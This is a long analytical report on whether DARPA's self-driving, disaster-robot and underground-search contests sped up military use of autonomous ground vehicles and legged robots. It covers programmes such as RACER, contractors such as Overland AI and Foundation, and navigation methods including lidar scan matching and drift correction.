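Stanley's lasers each measured a single line across the ground and relied on the car's forward motion to map a surface, so they were of little use for spotting a car coming from the side. The desert races had inspired David Hall, the head of Velodyne, to develop a lidar that spun 64 beams to measure the surroundings repeatedly in every direction. It cost $75,000 in 2007, according to Buntz, and became the standard sensor of the early self-driving industry. The cars that finished first and second in the Urban Challenge both carried one.

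Most of what the races produced went to the car industry first. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo. By June 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver. Competition among car-industry suppliers brought the price of a lidar down to a few hundred dollars. The probabilistic methods for combining sensor readings and the practice of learning from driving data also passed to the car industry, though neural networks trained on far more data have since replaced most of the methods Stanley used.

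Oshkosh and TORC Robotics continued with military work. Oshkosh had built TerraMax on a truck it already made for the Marine Corps, and it continued developing the system for the Marines. TORC, which DARPA lists among the six finishers of 2007, adapted its software to smaller Marine vehicles. By 2011 the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory was sponsoring both a driverless cargo truck and a small vehicle that could follow a soldier on foot. These appear to be the Oshkosh and TORC projects. If so, the lag from race to military prototype was at most six years for Oshkosh and four for TORC. Oshkosh's work was also close to military use from the start, because the company was a military supplier that had entered a military truck in a race run by a military agency.

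### Why the Army missed the goal

Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, gave the service's explanation in remarks reported in Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. She said unmanned vehicles had proved useful for certain jobs, such as neutralizing roadside bombs, but the one-third target was "pretty aggressive" and too expensive and technically difficult to reach.

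The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the Army's main attempt at self-driving, the Autonomous Navigation System. General Dynamics had been developing it since 2003 for up to 13 types of vehicle in Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan to replace much of its fleet with a network of lighter vehicles. The Pentagon began cancelling those vehicles in 2009. The Army then planned to put the navigation system on a new unmanned vehicle, intended partly to counter roadside bombs, but cancelled both in 2011.

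By then, about 90% of the system's hardware and 75% of its software were complete, according to GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012). The contractor had put the system on nine different vehicles and shown that it could avoid obstacles and follow a leading vehicle over varied terrain, but only at moderate speed. Work on driving faster and on safely following a person on foot was unfinished, and these may have been the hardest parts. The system had not reached independent testing. General Dynamics offered to finish the work already under way for $35 million, but the Army declined. The Army expected to free about $2.5 billion over five years by cancelling both the vehicle and its navigation system.

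Before giving up the system, the Army had asked a panel of robotics experts to compare it with six others, including Google's driverless car, which had come out of a race meant to help put unmanned vehicles into the Army. The panel took ten days, ran no field trials and used no test data. It concluded that the Army's system offered nothing unique in basic navigation, and since the Army had no formal requirement for such a capability, it saw no justification for further investment.

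Google's car was a poor substitute, however. GAO notes that the commercial systems had run almost exclusively on paved roads, while the Army's had demonstrated that it could drive off-road. The Google system would have cost an estimated $150,000 and the Army's $250,000, but much of the difference came from military requirements: sensors that an enemy would find harder to detect, enough sensors for the vehicle to reverse as fast as it drove forward, and electronics hardened against shock and interference. None of the panel's five measures covered these requirements.

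The Pentagon never validated a requirement for a vehicle of this kind, despite several attempts. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested unmanned vehicles for dealing with roadside bombs, but those requests ranked too low against other needs, partly because the bomb-detecting sensors were immature. Shyu is right about the difficulty, since nobody in 2015 could have supplied thousands of reliable robotic combat vehicles. But that doesn't explain why the Army didn't finish a limited system that mostly worked. The lack of an agreed use, which the 2002 committee had foreseen, explains that better.

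### Why road driving does not carry over to open ground

Self-driving cars improved greatly after 2007, largely because roads let engineers simplify the problem. A robotaxi company can survey a city in advance and map its lanes, signs and curves to within 5 to 10 centimeters. The car locates itself by matching its sensor data to the map. It then has to handle mainly what the map can't include, such as other cars and pedestrians, most of whom follow known rules.

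An army usually can't survey the ground before fighting over it, and rain, tracked vehicles or artillery may change that ground overnight. The enemy may jam GPS. There are no lanes, so software can no longer rely on the middle of a lane being safe.

Deciding what counts as an obstacle also becomes much harder. On a street, a vehicle should avoid almost anything that sticks up, but in a meadow, Stanley's height rule would mark half-meter grass as an obstacle. Its camera could not correct the mistake because it learned only the colors of ground that the lasers had already accepted. Ditches pose the opposite problem. They return few or no readings until the vehicle is close, and Stanley's planner treated unknown cells as drivable so that the car wouldn't swerve around puddles. That was sensible on a desert road, but on a battlefield it could send a vehicle into a ditch.

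Ethan Stump, an Army Research Laboratory scientist, makes the same complaint in the U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026), explaining that commercial software rests on assumptions that often fail for the Army, such as the existence of roads. In 2020 the head of automated systems at the Army's AI task force told FedScoop that the problem of novel surroundings was still "not solved", and that collecting and labeling training data was very expensive.

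### RACER

DARPA returned to the problem in 2021 with the Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) program. It was meant to produce an autonomy stack that would work on any vehicle with suitable sensors and drive off-road at useful speeds without relying on GPS or a premade map.

DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) compares RACER's perception software to a driver on a country road. At the top of a hill, the driver can't see the other side but doesn't brake, because roads rarely end there. A badly parked car and some traffic cones would make the same driver slow down. RACER's software similarly predicts ground that its sensors haven't observed, based on what it has learned elsewhere, and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It drives faster when the evidence is good and more cautiously when something doesn't fit. Stanley also inferred distant ground from nearby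 ground and slowed down when it couldn't, but it based those inferences only on the colors of the last stretch of road, while RACER's neural networks are trained in advance on many kinds of terrain. Stuart Young, who managed the program, said engineers could retrain a model for a new environment in a day, compared with weeks for earlier systems.

In October 2025, soldiers of the 36th Engineer Brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, used the RACER program's larger vehicle, built by Carnegie Robotics on a Textron chassis, to clear a lane through a minefield. The vehicle carried a rocket that drags a line of explosives across the mines. In November, a reconnaissance squadron of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, playing the enemy in a mock battle at Fort Irwin, California, used smaller RACER vehicles, which went on long-range scouting missions by themselves. Young argues that human scouts would otherwise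 have to go 12 or 15 kilometers into hostile territory.

These were demonstrations and exercises, and DARPA has published no count of how often a soldier had to intervene. They still went well beyond the 2005 Grand Challenge, because soldiers rather than the vehicles' engineers decided what the machines should do, and the vehicles had no predefined corridor to follow. In January 2026, as the program approached its end, DARPA said that the promise of the Grand Challenge "is being fulfilled 20 years later". That claim is fair if the promise was a vehicle that can take over a dangerous job, but it overstates progress toward Congress's goal of making a third of the fleet unmanned.

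The same announcement invited private investors to take the software into farming, mining and construction. It also named two companies that had grown out of the program, Overland AI and Field AI.

### What the services have bought

Overland AI has come closest to regular military use. Its co-founder, Byron Boots, was an academic studying machine learning with small radio-controlled cars when Army Research Laboratory scientists approached him at a conference in 2018. They invited him to apply his work to military vehicles and gave his group data, access to difficult terrain and the laboratory's software to build on. The company spun off from the University of Washington in 2022, while his team was competing in RACER. In April 2024, according to Army Recognition, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave it a prototype agreement worth up to $18.6 million to adapt its software for the Robotic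 Combat Vehicle, another attempt at an unmanned fighting vehicle.

The Army later cancelled that vehicle. In November 2026, Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* described the cancellation as one of a series of setbacks going back to Future Combat Systems. Shephard sees more progress with a small equipment carrier for infantry squads.

The Army has used the company's software for other tasks. Boots told Defense News (2026) that the company had supplied vehicles to the 173rd Airborne for breaching and resupply in exercises, and to the 82nd Airborne for reconnaissance over six months around a training rotation. The Army also gave the company $2 million to deliver vehicles to the 1st Cavalry Division for field use, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army picks Overland AI for autonomous ground vehicles*.

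In June 2026 the Marine Corps ordered production vehicles under a $19.7 million contract, with deliveries from early 2027, according to the GeekWire report. Boots told one outlet that the order was for "about a dozen" vehicles and another that it was for "more than a dozen". Thirteen vehicles would average about $1.5 million each, but DefenseScoop's *Overland AI lands Pentagon contract to produce autonomous ground vehicles* explains that the contract also covers software, spares and services. The vehicles will carry supplies for a mobile system that shoots down drones. A person will set the destination, and the vehicles will plan their own routes. By October the award had grown to $25 million and extended to the Army and special operations forces, according to Nexithon Technologies' investor newsletter *The First Robot Contract* (2026).

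Self-driving technology has also reached the services through companies that automate trucks. Harshberger reported in *Army Moves on Self-Driving Battlefield Vehicles With Award* that Kodiak, a self-driving truck startup, won an Army contract worth up to $49.9 million to automate vehicles for difficult terrain. The Robotic Combat Vehicle program also led that effort. In February 2026 the Marines hired Kodiak to put its driving software on ROGUE-Fires, an unmanned truck that carries an anti-ship missile launcher. Kodiak AI describes the software as dual-use, and its chief executive said in a press release quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the company had tested the system extensively in earlier work with the military. In January 2025, Forterra, another driverless-vehicle company, had won a contract to automate the same truck.

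Oshkosh builds ROGUE-Fires, a missile launcher that Marines operate by remote control. Janes' *US marines to upgrade robotic launcher vehicle* reports awards of more than $29 million to Oshkosh for new sensors and better obstacle avoidance and route following. This is the longest continuous connection between the races and a weapon, but it is through the company's history, and there's no sign that any TerraMax code survives in the launcher. The upgrades concern only how the truck drives and give it no role in choosing the missile's target.

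The Army is still mostly testing self-driving vehicles. In August 2025 it divided about $15.5 million among Forterra, Overland and Scout AI to put their commercial software on infantry vehicles, and soldiers were due to evaluate the prototypes in May 2026 (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). A year after those awards, American Rheinmetall won a contract for self-driving supply vehicles, with Forterra and the truck maker Harbinger as partners (FleetOwner, 2026, *American Rheinmetall secures contract for autonomous hybrid UGVs supporting U.S. Army sustainment*). In December 2026 the Army was preparing for an event in Minnesota to test robots that would haul supplies in the Arctic (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*).

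About 20 years passed between Stanley's win and an exercise in which soldiers used a comparable off-road capability, and just under 21 between the win and Overland's production contract. That contract came eight years after the Army first approached Boots. The eight-year figure is more informative because it tracks the software the Marines bought and the people behind it.

### Would the military have had it anyway?

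The Army had started paying for autonomous driving before the first race. DARPA also funded a separate program on learning for ground robots, in which Konolige, Agrawal and colleagues built a small robot that used stereo cameras and could usually reach a goal several hundred meters away across open country (*Mapping, Navigation, and Learning for Off-Road Traversal*, 2009). Both efforts would very probably have gone ahead without a prize. When the Army cancelled its navigation system, it lacked an agreed use for the system at least as much as it lacked good software. For the first ten years, the races therefore probably made almost no difference to what the Army had in the field. They may have helped the Marines obtain prototypes a few years sooner by giving Oshkosh and TORC a reason and a deadline to build them.

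The better argument for the races is that they started an industry whose products later became useful to armed forces. In 2007, one Velodyne lidar cost 30% of what the Army expected to pay for an entire navigation system. The military alone probably would not have bought enough lidars to bring the price down to hundreds of dollars. Kodiak's driving software exists because investors believed in self-driving trucks, and the success of the races and then of Google's project did much to persuade them.

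But self-driving research began before DARPA offered its prize. Thrun and colleagues cite systems from the 1990s that had already produced impressive results in traffic, and car companies had commercial reasons to pursue it. The races probably brought the industry forward by some years. It is harder to say how much the military benefited, because the industry relied on roads, maps and GPS, which military vehicles may lack.

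The races contributed less to Overland than DARPA suggested in its anniversary material. Army scientists recruited the company's founder, the Army and DARPA paid for much of the research, and the company intended from the start to sell to the military. The civilian contribution was university research on machine learning, which the Army could have found in several places. Boots was one of many academics working with the Army's laboratory, so if he had turned the Army down in 2018, it would probably have bought similar software from someone else.

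## Humanoid and legged robots built for disaster response

DARPA modeled its next large contest, for robots that could work inside a damaged building, on the self-driving races. On March 12, 2011, the day after an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, workers went into the dark reactor buildings to vent hydrogen by hand, but they reached their radiation limits and had to turn back. Hydrogen explosions wrecked much of the plant in the following days. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, recounts in *Robot to the rescue* (2013) that the PackBots and other robots sent to help came too late to prevent the explosions, because plant staff needed weeks to finish training on them.

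### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA announced the contest in April 2012 and put nearly $100 million into it, according to a Washington Post figure cited in Roll Call's *Military Robotics Competition Raises Questions on War Applications*. DARPA funded 13 teams for the 2013 trials. Seven wrote software for Atlas, a humanoid that Boston Dynamics had built with DARPA money, and six designed their own robots. Other teams funded themselves, including the eventual winner, from the South Korean university KAIST. Most entrants came from universities and research institutes, but Lockheed Martin and TORC, one of the Urban Challenge finishers, also led teams.

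At the DARPA Robotics Challenge trials, held on a Florida racetrack in December 2013, each robot had up to 30 minutes for each of eight tasks: driving a utility vehicle, crossing rough ground, climbing a ladder, clearing debris from a doorway, opening doors, cutting through a wall, closing valves, and connecting a fire hose. At the final in Pomona, California, on June 5 and 6, 2015, the robots had about an hour to complete a continuous course. They had to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task such as moving an electrical plug, cross rubble, and climb stairs. DARPA no longer allowed power cables or safety ropes. DARPA's published scores show that the rankings changed in the 18 months between the two events.

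| Team | Trials, 2013 (out of 32) | Final, 2015 (out of 8) | Time in final |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, South Korea | 8 | 8 | 44 min 28 s |
| IHMC Robotics, Florida | 20 | 8 | 50 min 26 s |
| Tartan Rescue, Carnegie Mellon | 18 | 8 | 55 min 15 s |
| NimbRo Rescue, Germany | did not compete | 7 | 34 min 0 s |
| RoboSimian, NASA | 14 | 7 | 47 min 59 s |
| MIT | 16 | 7 | 50 min 25 s |
| SCHAFT, Japan | 27 | withdrew after Google bought it | |

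KAIST had learned from the trials that wheels work better than legs on flat floors. Its new robot, DRC-HUBO, had wheels on its knees, as Science News noted, so it could kneel and roll between tasks and stand up for the stairs. The design suited the course well, but a real disaster site might have no flat floor. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* criticizes the contest for keeping only one of the eight tasks DARPA first proposed intact and for leaving out the promised rubble between the vehicle and the door.

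Many robots fell at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' accounts of their own errors. They judged that only two of the teams that tried every task would have got through both days if nobody had been able to rescue the robot. One of those teams was Atkeson's own. They thought none of the robots could have coped with Fukushima.

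### What the operator decided

DARPA deliberately degraded the radio link, because steel, concrete and overloaded networks do the same in a disaster. According to Communications of the ACM's *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios*, the link in the trials at times carried only 100 kilobits a second, with a half-second delay. In the final, a link of 9,600 bits a second stayed open, while a faster one for pictures came and went. DRC-HUBO's main camera took images of 1,288 by 964 pixels. At 24 bits per pixel, one uncompressed image would have needed

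1,288 × 964 × 24 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 3,100 seconds

on the slow link, or about 52 minutes. KAIST finished the whole course in less.

An operator can't steer a robot's arm joint by joint over such a link, so the robot has to do part of the work. DARPA called this supervised autonomy. The operator gives an order such as "open the door", and the robot finds the handle, applies the right force and moves its limbs.

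MIT's method for a valve shows how a team could divide the work. The operator looked at the scene through the robot's sensors and marked the valve on a screen. The software fitted a stored template to it, which gave the valve's center c and the axis it turned on. If the hand gripped the rim at point p₀, then turning the valve by an angle θ meant moving the hand along the path

p(θ) = c + R(θ)(p₀ − c),

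where R(θ) is a rotation about the axis. The operator had only to say which way to turn and how far, which takes a few bytes, and the software worked out the joint movements.

Other teams divided the work similarly. Operators found and identified objects, chose what to do next and corrected footsteps, while the robots kept their balance, planned their steps and moved their limbs. KAIST deliberately left recognition to people because it did not trust software to get it right every time. Three operators ran its robot by choosing and adjusting prepared poses, according to *Supervised Autonomous Locomotion and Manipulation for Disaster Response with a Centaur-like Robot* (2018). Pratt told The Robot Report that the autonomy was "at the task level, not at the mission level". Even that description overstated the autonomy of some teams' robots, whose software held a single plan for each task because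 the teams knew the course layout in advance. Atkeson and colleagues found that operators on each of the top six teams made a major error that led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task.

### The dispute over its purpose

Pratt said the aim was disaster response, but he never denied that the results could have military uses. In 2013 he wrote that the contest would not develop lethal or fully autonomous systems, but that some of its technology, like that of factory robots, might end up in them. When critics raised "killer robots" at the final, he answered that cheap and effective weapons already existed. The World's *Eight simple tasks* quotes him as adding that the contest robots cost about $1 million each and could barely walk.

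Illah Nourbakhsh, one of the few academic roboticists who took no military money, thought disaster-response robots had obvious military uses. In an NPR report carried by KUNC, he argued that a robot able to drive a car, climb a ladder and use a jackhammer could also handle an AK-47 or operate ordinary military machines. He also feared that such research was hastening the day when robots decide whom to kill. Peter Singer, who writes about robots in war, said in the same report that people should remember that the D in DARPA stands for "Defense."

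Pratt's reply was sound in 2015, but it depended on the robots staying expensive and clumsy. Nourbakhsh was right about the hands, but the contest did much less to justify his larger fear, because the teams mostly left people to recognize objects and choose among them. The contest's clearest military value, which neither man stressed in these exchanges, was in developing robots that can finish a task after their radios fail. That ability is as useful to soldiers whose enemy is jamming them as it is in a collapsed building.

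DARPA's motives are hard to test, but its prediction and Nourbakhsh's can be compared with what the robots' makers did next.

### From HUBO to a South Korean army trial

KAIST had been building HUBO humanoids for about a decade when its humanoid research center spun off Rainbow Robotics in 2011, a year before the DARPA Robotics Challenge began. Rainbow and the university's laboratory built DRC-HUBO together.

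In April 2022 Rainbow agreed to work with Hyundai Rotem, a maker of trains and military equipment. That August, South Korea's arms procurement agency launched a two-year project with Hyundai Rotem to develop a four-legged robot for counter-terrorism. Kim reports in *Four-legged robot for counter-terrorism operations to be introduced* that the partners planned to modify the hardware and software of Rainbow's civilian four-legged robot for the army. Hyundai Rotem would integrate the system. The planned attachments included an arm, a remotely controlled weapon, flashbang grenades and a tear gas dispenser.

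Hyundai Rotem delivered four of the robots in August 2024, according to Janes (2024). Each weighed 40 kilograms, could carry up to 10 kilograms, walked at about 4 kilometers an hour and operated for about 90 minutes. The Special Warfare Command and a front-line division were to test them for six months. The Korea Times (2024) reported that a remotely operated handgun could be fitted. KED Global's *Rainbow Robotics develops 4-legged counter-terrorism robot* (2024) said the robot would be the army's first four-legged robot if it passed the tests.

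The trial came nine years after DRC-HUBO's win and two years after the development agreement. The two-year span is the better measure of how long the adaptation took, because the army's robot is a different machine. The company and its engineers connect it to the contest, but no account of the project traces any part or code to DRC-HUBO.

The South Korean army seems not to have bought many such robots. The defense ministry was still considering robots for surveillance, reconnaissance and logistics (Shin, *South Korea Exploring Using Hyundai Robots as Army Numbers Fall*, 2026). One candidate is Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai Motor Group owns. Hyundai Rotem was still winning research money, including for a system to control several types of robot together (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Rotem wins 2 state-backed R&D projects for AI robotics*, 2026). The army had access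 to two suppliers of four-legged robots, so it would probably have tried one by the mid-2020s even if KAIST had never competed in the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals in California.

### FEDOR's pistols

Russia's emergencies ministry commissioned the humanoid robot FEDOR for a civilian project called Rescuer. The company Android Technics developed it with the Advanced Research Fund, a state body that pays for defense research. By 2017 the robot had screwed in a light bulb, put a key in a lock, opened an apartment door and driven a car, and in April of that year it fired pistols with both hands.

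TASS's *Russia's new humanoid robot practices target shooting* quotes Dmitry Rogozin, then the deputy prime minister for defense and space, as saying that shooting taught the robot, FEDOR, to set priorities and make decisions. The official explanation also described the shooting as practice in fine motor skills. The demonstration bears out Nourbakhsh's remark about hands almost literally. It is poor evidence of military autonomy, because Rogozin did not say who chose the targets or how much of the aiming the robot did, and the next job TASS mentions for FEDOR is as the sole passenger on a spacecraft. The demonstration also does not show that any military unit had bought the robot or trained with it.

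### Boston Dynamics and the return route

Boston Dynamics developed legged robots for the military before it built one for disaster response. DARPA paid for BigDog, a four-legged load carrier that first walked in 2005, and for its larger successor LS3, the Legged Squad Support System, which was meant to carry an infantry squad's equipment. Atlas came later, and when the rescue contest began, the US Commerce Department classed it as a munition. MIT, which does not allow munitions on campus, could not accept its robot until August 2013, after the government reclassified it as a "sensitive device".

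The Marines abandoned LS3 in 2015 after trying it, chiefly because it was too loud. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) lists noise, oil leaks, complexity, cost and low efficiency among the reasons engineers lost interest in hydraulics. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, so designers geared them down heavily. The rotor's inertia as felt at the joint grows with the square of the gear ratio, so it is 100 times the rotor's own inertia at 10 to 1 but 10,000 times at 100 to 1, which makes the leg stiff and easy to damage when the foot hits the ground. Wider, flatter motors with enough torque to need little gearing solved most of this problem, and also let engineers control the force at a joint by controlling the current.

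Walking software improved through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to walk by trial and error in simulation over the equivalent of thousands of hours. Engineers vary the simulated conditions so that the program also works on a real robot. Frey and colleagues write that the first big gain in robustness came with four-legged robots, which have more ways to recover from a stumble than two-legged ones. This helps explain why armies have tested far more robot dogs than humanoids.

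Very little of this came from the DARPA contest. The Atlas robots were mainly hydraulic and DRC-HUBO had heavily geared joints, and by 2015, when they competed, both kinds of body were near the end of their development. Boston Dynamics passed from Google to SoftBank to Hyundai, and sold Spot as a civilian machine that it pledged not to arm. If South Korea does use Spot for front-line surveillance, a technology first developed with military funding will have returned to military use after years of commercial development.

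### The runner-up's robots and the humanoids in Ukraine

The strongest link between the contest and military humanoids is IHMC, a research institute in Pensacola, Florida, whose team came second. IHMC kept developing the software it had begun for the contest. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) traces that work over a decade and lists its funding, which includes US Office of Naval Research awards named "Fast Behaviors" and "SquadBot", and a separate agreement titled "Breaching", the military term for forcing a way through an obstacle or into a building.

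Doors are the main benchmark. In 2021 IHMC's Atlas took 106 seconds to get through a door it had to pull open. In April 2024 Nadia, a humanoid that IHMC built with Boardwalk Robotics, took 19 seconds. The software could also detect a failed pull by checking whether the handle had moved and whether the hand was still near it. If the latch had not opened or the hand had slipped off, the robot reached for the handle again. In one test a person disrupted the attempt five times, and Nadia still got through.

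In July 2024 the team gave the Office of Naval Research a demonstration. Nadia entered a mock building, searched its rooms, cleared a blocked doorway, moved a couch to uncover a hidden object and finished with a salute, all in 7 minutes and 45 seconds. Calvert is frank about how fragile this was. The run joined seven difficult actions, and if each works 90% of the time, all seven work only

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

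of the time. The real success rates were lower than 90%, so Calvert thinks the team succeeded that day because it had prepared the starting conditions carefully. Two weeks earlier, Nadia had fallen after opening the third of three doors.

The name Boardwalk reappears in the history of Foundation Future Industries, the startup that makes Phantom, the best-known military humanoid. Foundation holds $24 million in Pentagon contracts. Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* describes a single deal, but The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* describes several research contracts, some for testing humanoids in breaching. Foundation inherited some of these contracts, including an Air Force award of about $1.8 million, when it acquired "a company called Boardwalk". This is very probably IHMC's partner. If so, people and contracts passed from a partner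 of the contest's runner-up to a company that sells humanoids to the military. The contracts do not show whether Phantom uses any of IHMC's designs or software.

In 2026 Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine for trials in logistics and reconnaissance. The batteries ran down too soon, the bodies let in dust and moisture, and the robots could not carry heavy loads. The robots also needed stronger joints and the ability to get up after a fall, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). In 2013 Pratt had already asked for robots that could survive a fall. The company announced an improved model in November, with production due to begin in early 2027, although it had run short of cash in October and paid its staff late.

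Reports differ on whether the robots in Ukraine carried weapons. Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026) calls them armed, and ntv's *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026) includes a picture of one loading a mortar. InternetUA calls the trials noncombat and says that Foundation has not ruled out building armed versions if the US military asks for them. InternetUA's account is more specific and fits better with the reported faults, most of which concern carrying and walking. Foundation says a human should keep the final decision on using force. Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) reports that Foundation's chief executive, who is selling the robots, thinks humanoids could go to war as early as 2027.

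### What armies actually use

Ukraine's ground robots carried out about 66,000 missions in the first half of 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Ukraiński Terminator”. Pierwsze roboty humanoidalne przechodzą testy* (2026). By comparison, the trial of humanoids involved two robots. In *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, Amir (2026) expects simpler wheeled machines to remain preferable to humanoids because they are cheaper and easier to build in large numbers. No army is known to have made humanoids regular equipment.

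Four-legged robots are further along than humanoids in military use. The US military is testing them for reconnaissance, and the Air Force has used them to patrol Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida since 2021, though guarding a base is among the less demanding jobs. Chinese soldiers demonstrated one with a rifle mounted on its back at a 2024 exercise with Cambodia. Neither robot came out of the rescue contest, which is the best reason to think armies would have had robot dogs without it.

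The contest probably did make a difference for humanoids, mainly by paying dozens of engineers to spend two or three years working out how a person can direct a walking robot over a bad communications link. Calvert was one of these engineers, hired in 2014 to help prepare for the contest. IHMC kept working on the problem after the prize money was gone. The Navy could have funded the same research without a rescue contest, as it did afterward, but it would have started with a smaller group that had not seen its robot fall in a public trial.

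## Underground search competitions and navigation without GPS

In the final of DARPA's 2015 rescue contest, a slow radio link to the robots stayed open throughout. In a mine, a robot can lose contact completely after a few bends in the tunnel. It also has no GPS, so it has to find its own way, keep track of where it has been and get its findings back to people outside. DARPA designed its next large robot contest, the Subterranean Challenge of 2018 to 2021, around these problems.

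### The Subterranean Challenge

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022), the winning team's account, reports that the contest cost $82 million. More than 300 people in 20 teams took part. DARPA funded some teams from the start, while others funded themselves.

The first round took place in August 2019 in a research coal mine in Pittsburgh, and the second in February 2020 in a nuclear power plant in Washington State that had never opened. The pandemic forced DARPA to cancel the cave round, but a simulated version went ahead. According to The Robot Report, fully autonomous virtual robots searched eight caves in it. The final, in September 2021, combined tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves in a single course inside the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky.

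Each finalist had 60 minutes to find as many of 40 objects as it could. The objects included cellphones, backpacks, ropes, helmets, gas-filled rooms and heated mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team earned one point for each report that gave the correct type of object and a location within 5 meters of its surveyed position. DARPA limited the number of reports to discourage guessing and allowed only one person per team to communicate with the robots.

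| Team | Members include | Score in final |
|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | University of Nevada, Reno; ETH Zurich; Sierra Nevada Corporation | 23 |
| CSIRO Data61 | Australia's national science agency; Emesent; Georgia Tech | 23 |
| MARBLE | University of Colorado; Scientific Systems Company | 18 |
| Explorer | Carnegie Mellon University; Oregon State University | 17 |
| CoSTAR | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory; MIT; KAIST | 13 |

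These are the top five scores in Robotics 24/7's *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event*. CSIRO's team made the last run of the competition, a few hours after CERBERUS, and tied CERBERUS near the end of its run. DARPA applied its tie-break rules and gave CERBERUS the $2 million first prize and CSIRO $1 million. Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023) write in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* that their team was one minute, one centimeter or one extra report away from first place. Both leaders missed 17 of the 40 objects. Carnegie Mellon University reported that Explorer's robots covered more of the course than any other team's, but Explorer came fourth, so covering the course was clearly only part of the task.

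DARPA designed the contest with first responders, and Kottege and colleagues describe its main scenario as a rescue after a mine collapse, an earthquake or a cave accident. Tranzatto and colleagues write of "military and civilian first responders". *CERBERUS* (2022), an earlier paper from the same team, describes the main goal as quickly informing small teams about to enter an unknown underground space. That description fits an infantry squad as well as a mine rescue crew. The military was funding a task that was civilian in form. Most of the leading entrants were academic, but two of the top three teams included a defense contractor, Sierra Nevada Corporation in CERBERUS and Scientific Systems Company in MARBLE.

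### How a robot explores without GPS or a map

A robot first has to estimate its own motion. Its inertial sensors measure how fast it is turning and accelerating, and software adds up these measurements to get a heading and position. The totals soon go wrong. A constant error b in the measured acceleration causes a position error of

½bt²

after t seconds. If b is 0.01 meters per second squared, the error is 5 millimeters after one second but 18 meters after a minute.

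Lidar keeps this error in check. The software compares each new scan with the previous one, or with the map so far, and looks for the rotation R and shift d that make

Σ |Rpᵢ + d − qᵢ|²

as small as possible, where pᵢ is a point in the new scan and qᵢ is the nearest point in the old one. It pairs up the points, moves the scan, pairs them again, and repeats until the match stops improving. The inertial sensors supply the starting guess, without which the software might settle on a wrong match. The final R and d describe how the robot moved, and they also show where the new points belong on the map.

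The method works badly in a long, smooth tunnel because the walls look much the same after the robot moves forward. Dust and smoke also interfere with it. CoSTAR, the team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), kept separate motion estimates from ordinary cameras, thermal cameras, radar and wheel rotation, and weighted them by how reliable each seemed at the time.

Small matching errors remain, and they add up. If they come to 1% of the distance traveled, then after 500 meters the robot's estimated position is off by

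0.01 × 500 = 5 meters,

which uses up DARPA's entire allowance. The starting direction matters just as much. Robots measured positions from markers on the starting gate, as Robinson (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, describes. A robot that misjudged the gate's direction by 0.57 degrees would misplace an object 500 meters straight ahead by 5 meters even if it made no other error. Explorer used a surveying instrument to get the direction right.

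A robot can correct drift when it recognizes a place it has already visited. Suppose a tunnel forms a 500-meter loop, and the robot returns to its starting point with an estimate that is 5 meters too far east. The software matches the current scan to the one it stored at the start and concludes that the two positions should coincide. The simplest correction shifts each point on the route west in proportion to the distance traveled:

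correction at distance s = 5 × s ÷ 500.

The correction moves the recorded position of a backpack found after 400 meters by 4 meters. If the drift built up steadily, that position is now right. If all 5 meters of drift came from a single slip after 100 meters, the backpack's position is still 1 meter off, and that of an object found just after the slip is 4 meters off. Real software therefore makes larger corrections where it has less confidence in the measurements. The correction also lets the robot start its next 500 meters from an accurate position. Without it, the robot would start 5 meters off and, if it kept drifting at the same rate in the same direction, end 10 meters off.

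Recognition can also make a map worse if the software mistakes one junction for another and pulls two distant places together on the map. Recognition does little to correct the map of a dead-end tunnel, because a robot that has drawn the tunnel 5 meters too long can match its surroundings to the same faulty map all the way back. The contest's accuracy limit was loose enough that CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, a Czech and Canadian team, met it in the tunnel and urban rounds with this kind of correction switched off.

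To decide where to go next, the software divides space into free, occupied and unknown cells and looks for frontiers, where free cells border unknown ones. A simple rule is to divide the amount of new space each frontier is likely to reveal by the time it would take to reach. If one frontier is 10 seconds away and should reveal 20 cubic meters, while another is 60 seconds away and should reveal 300, the farther one is better, at 5 cubic meters per second against 2. For the final, CSIRO's engineers made their software look for frontiers that a robot could drive to and consider where the other robots were when it assigned tasks. In the earlier rounds, Explorer's software had instead measured the surfaces that the cameras had not yet seen, since a lidar can map a room without revealing that there is a phone on the floor.

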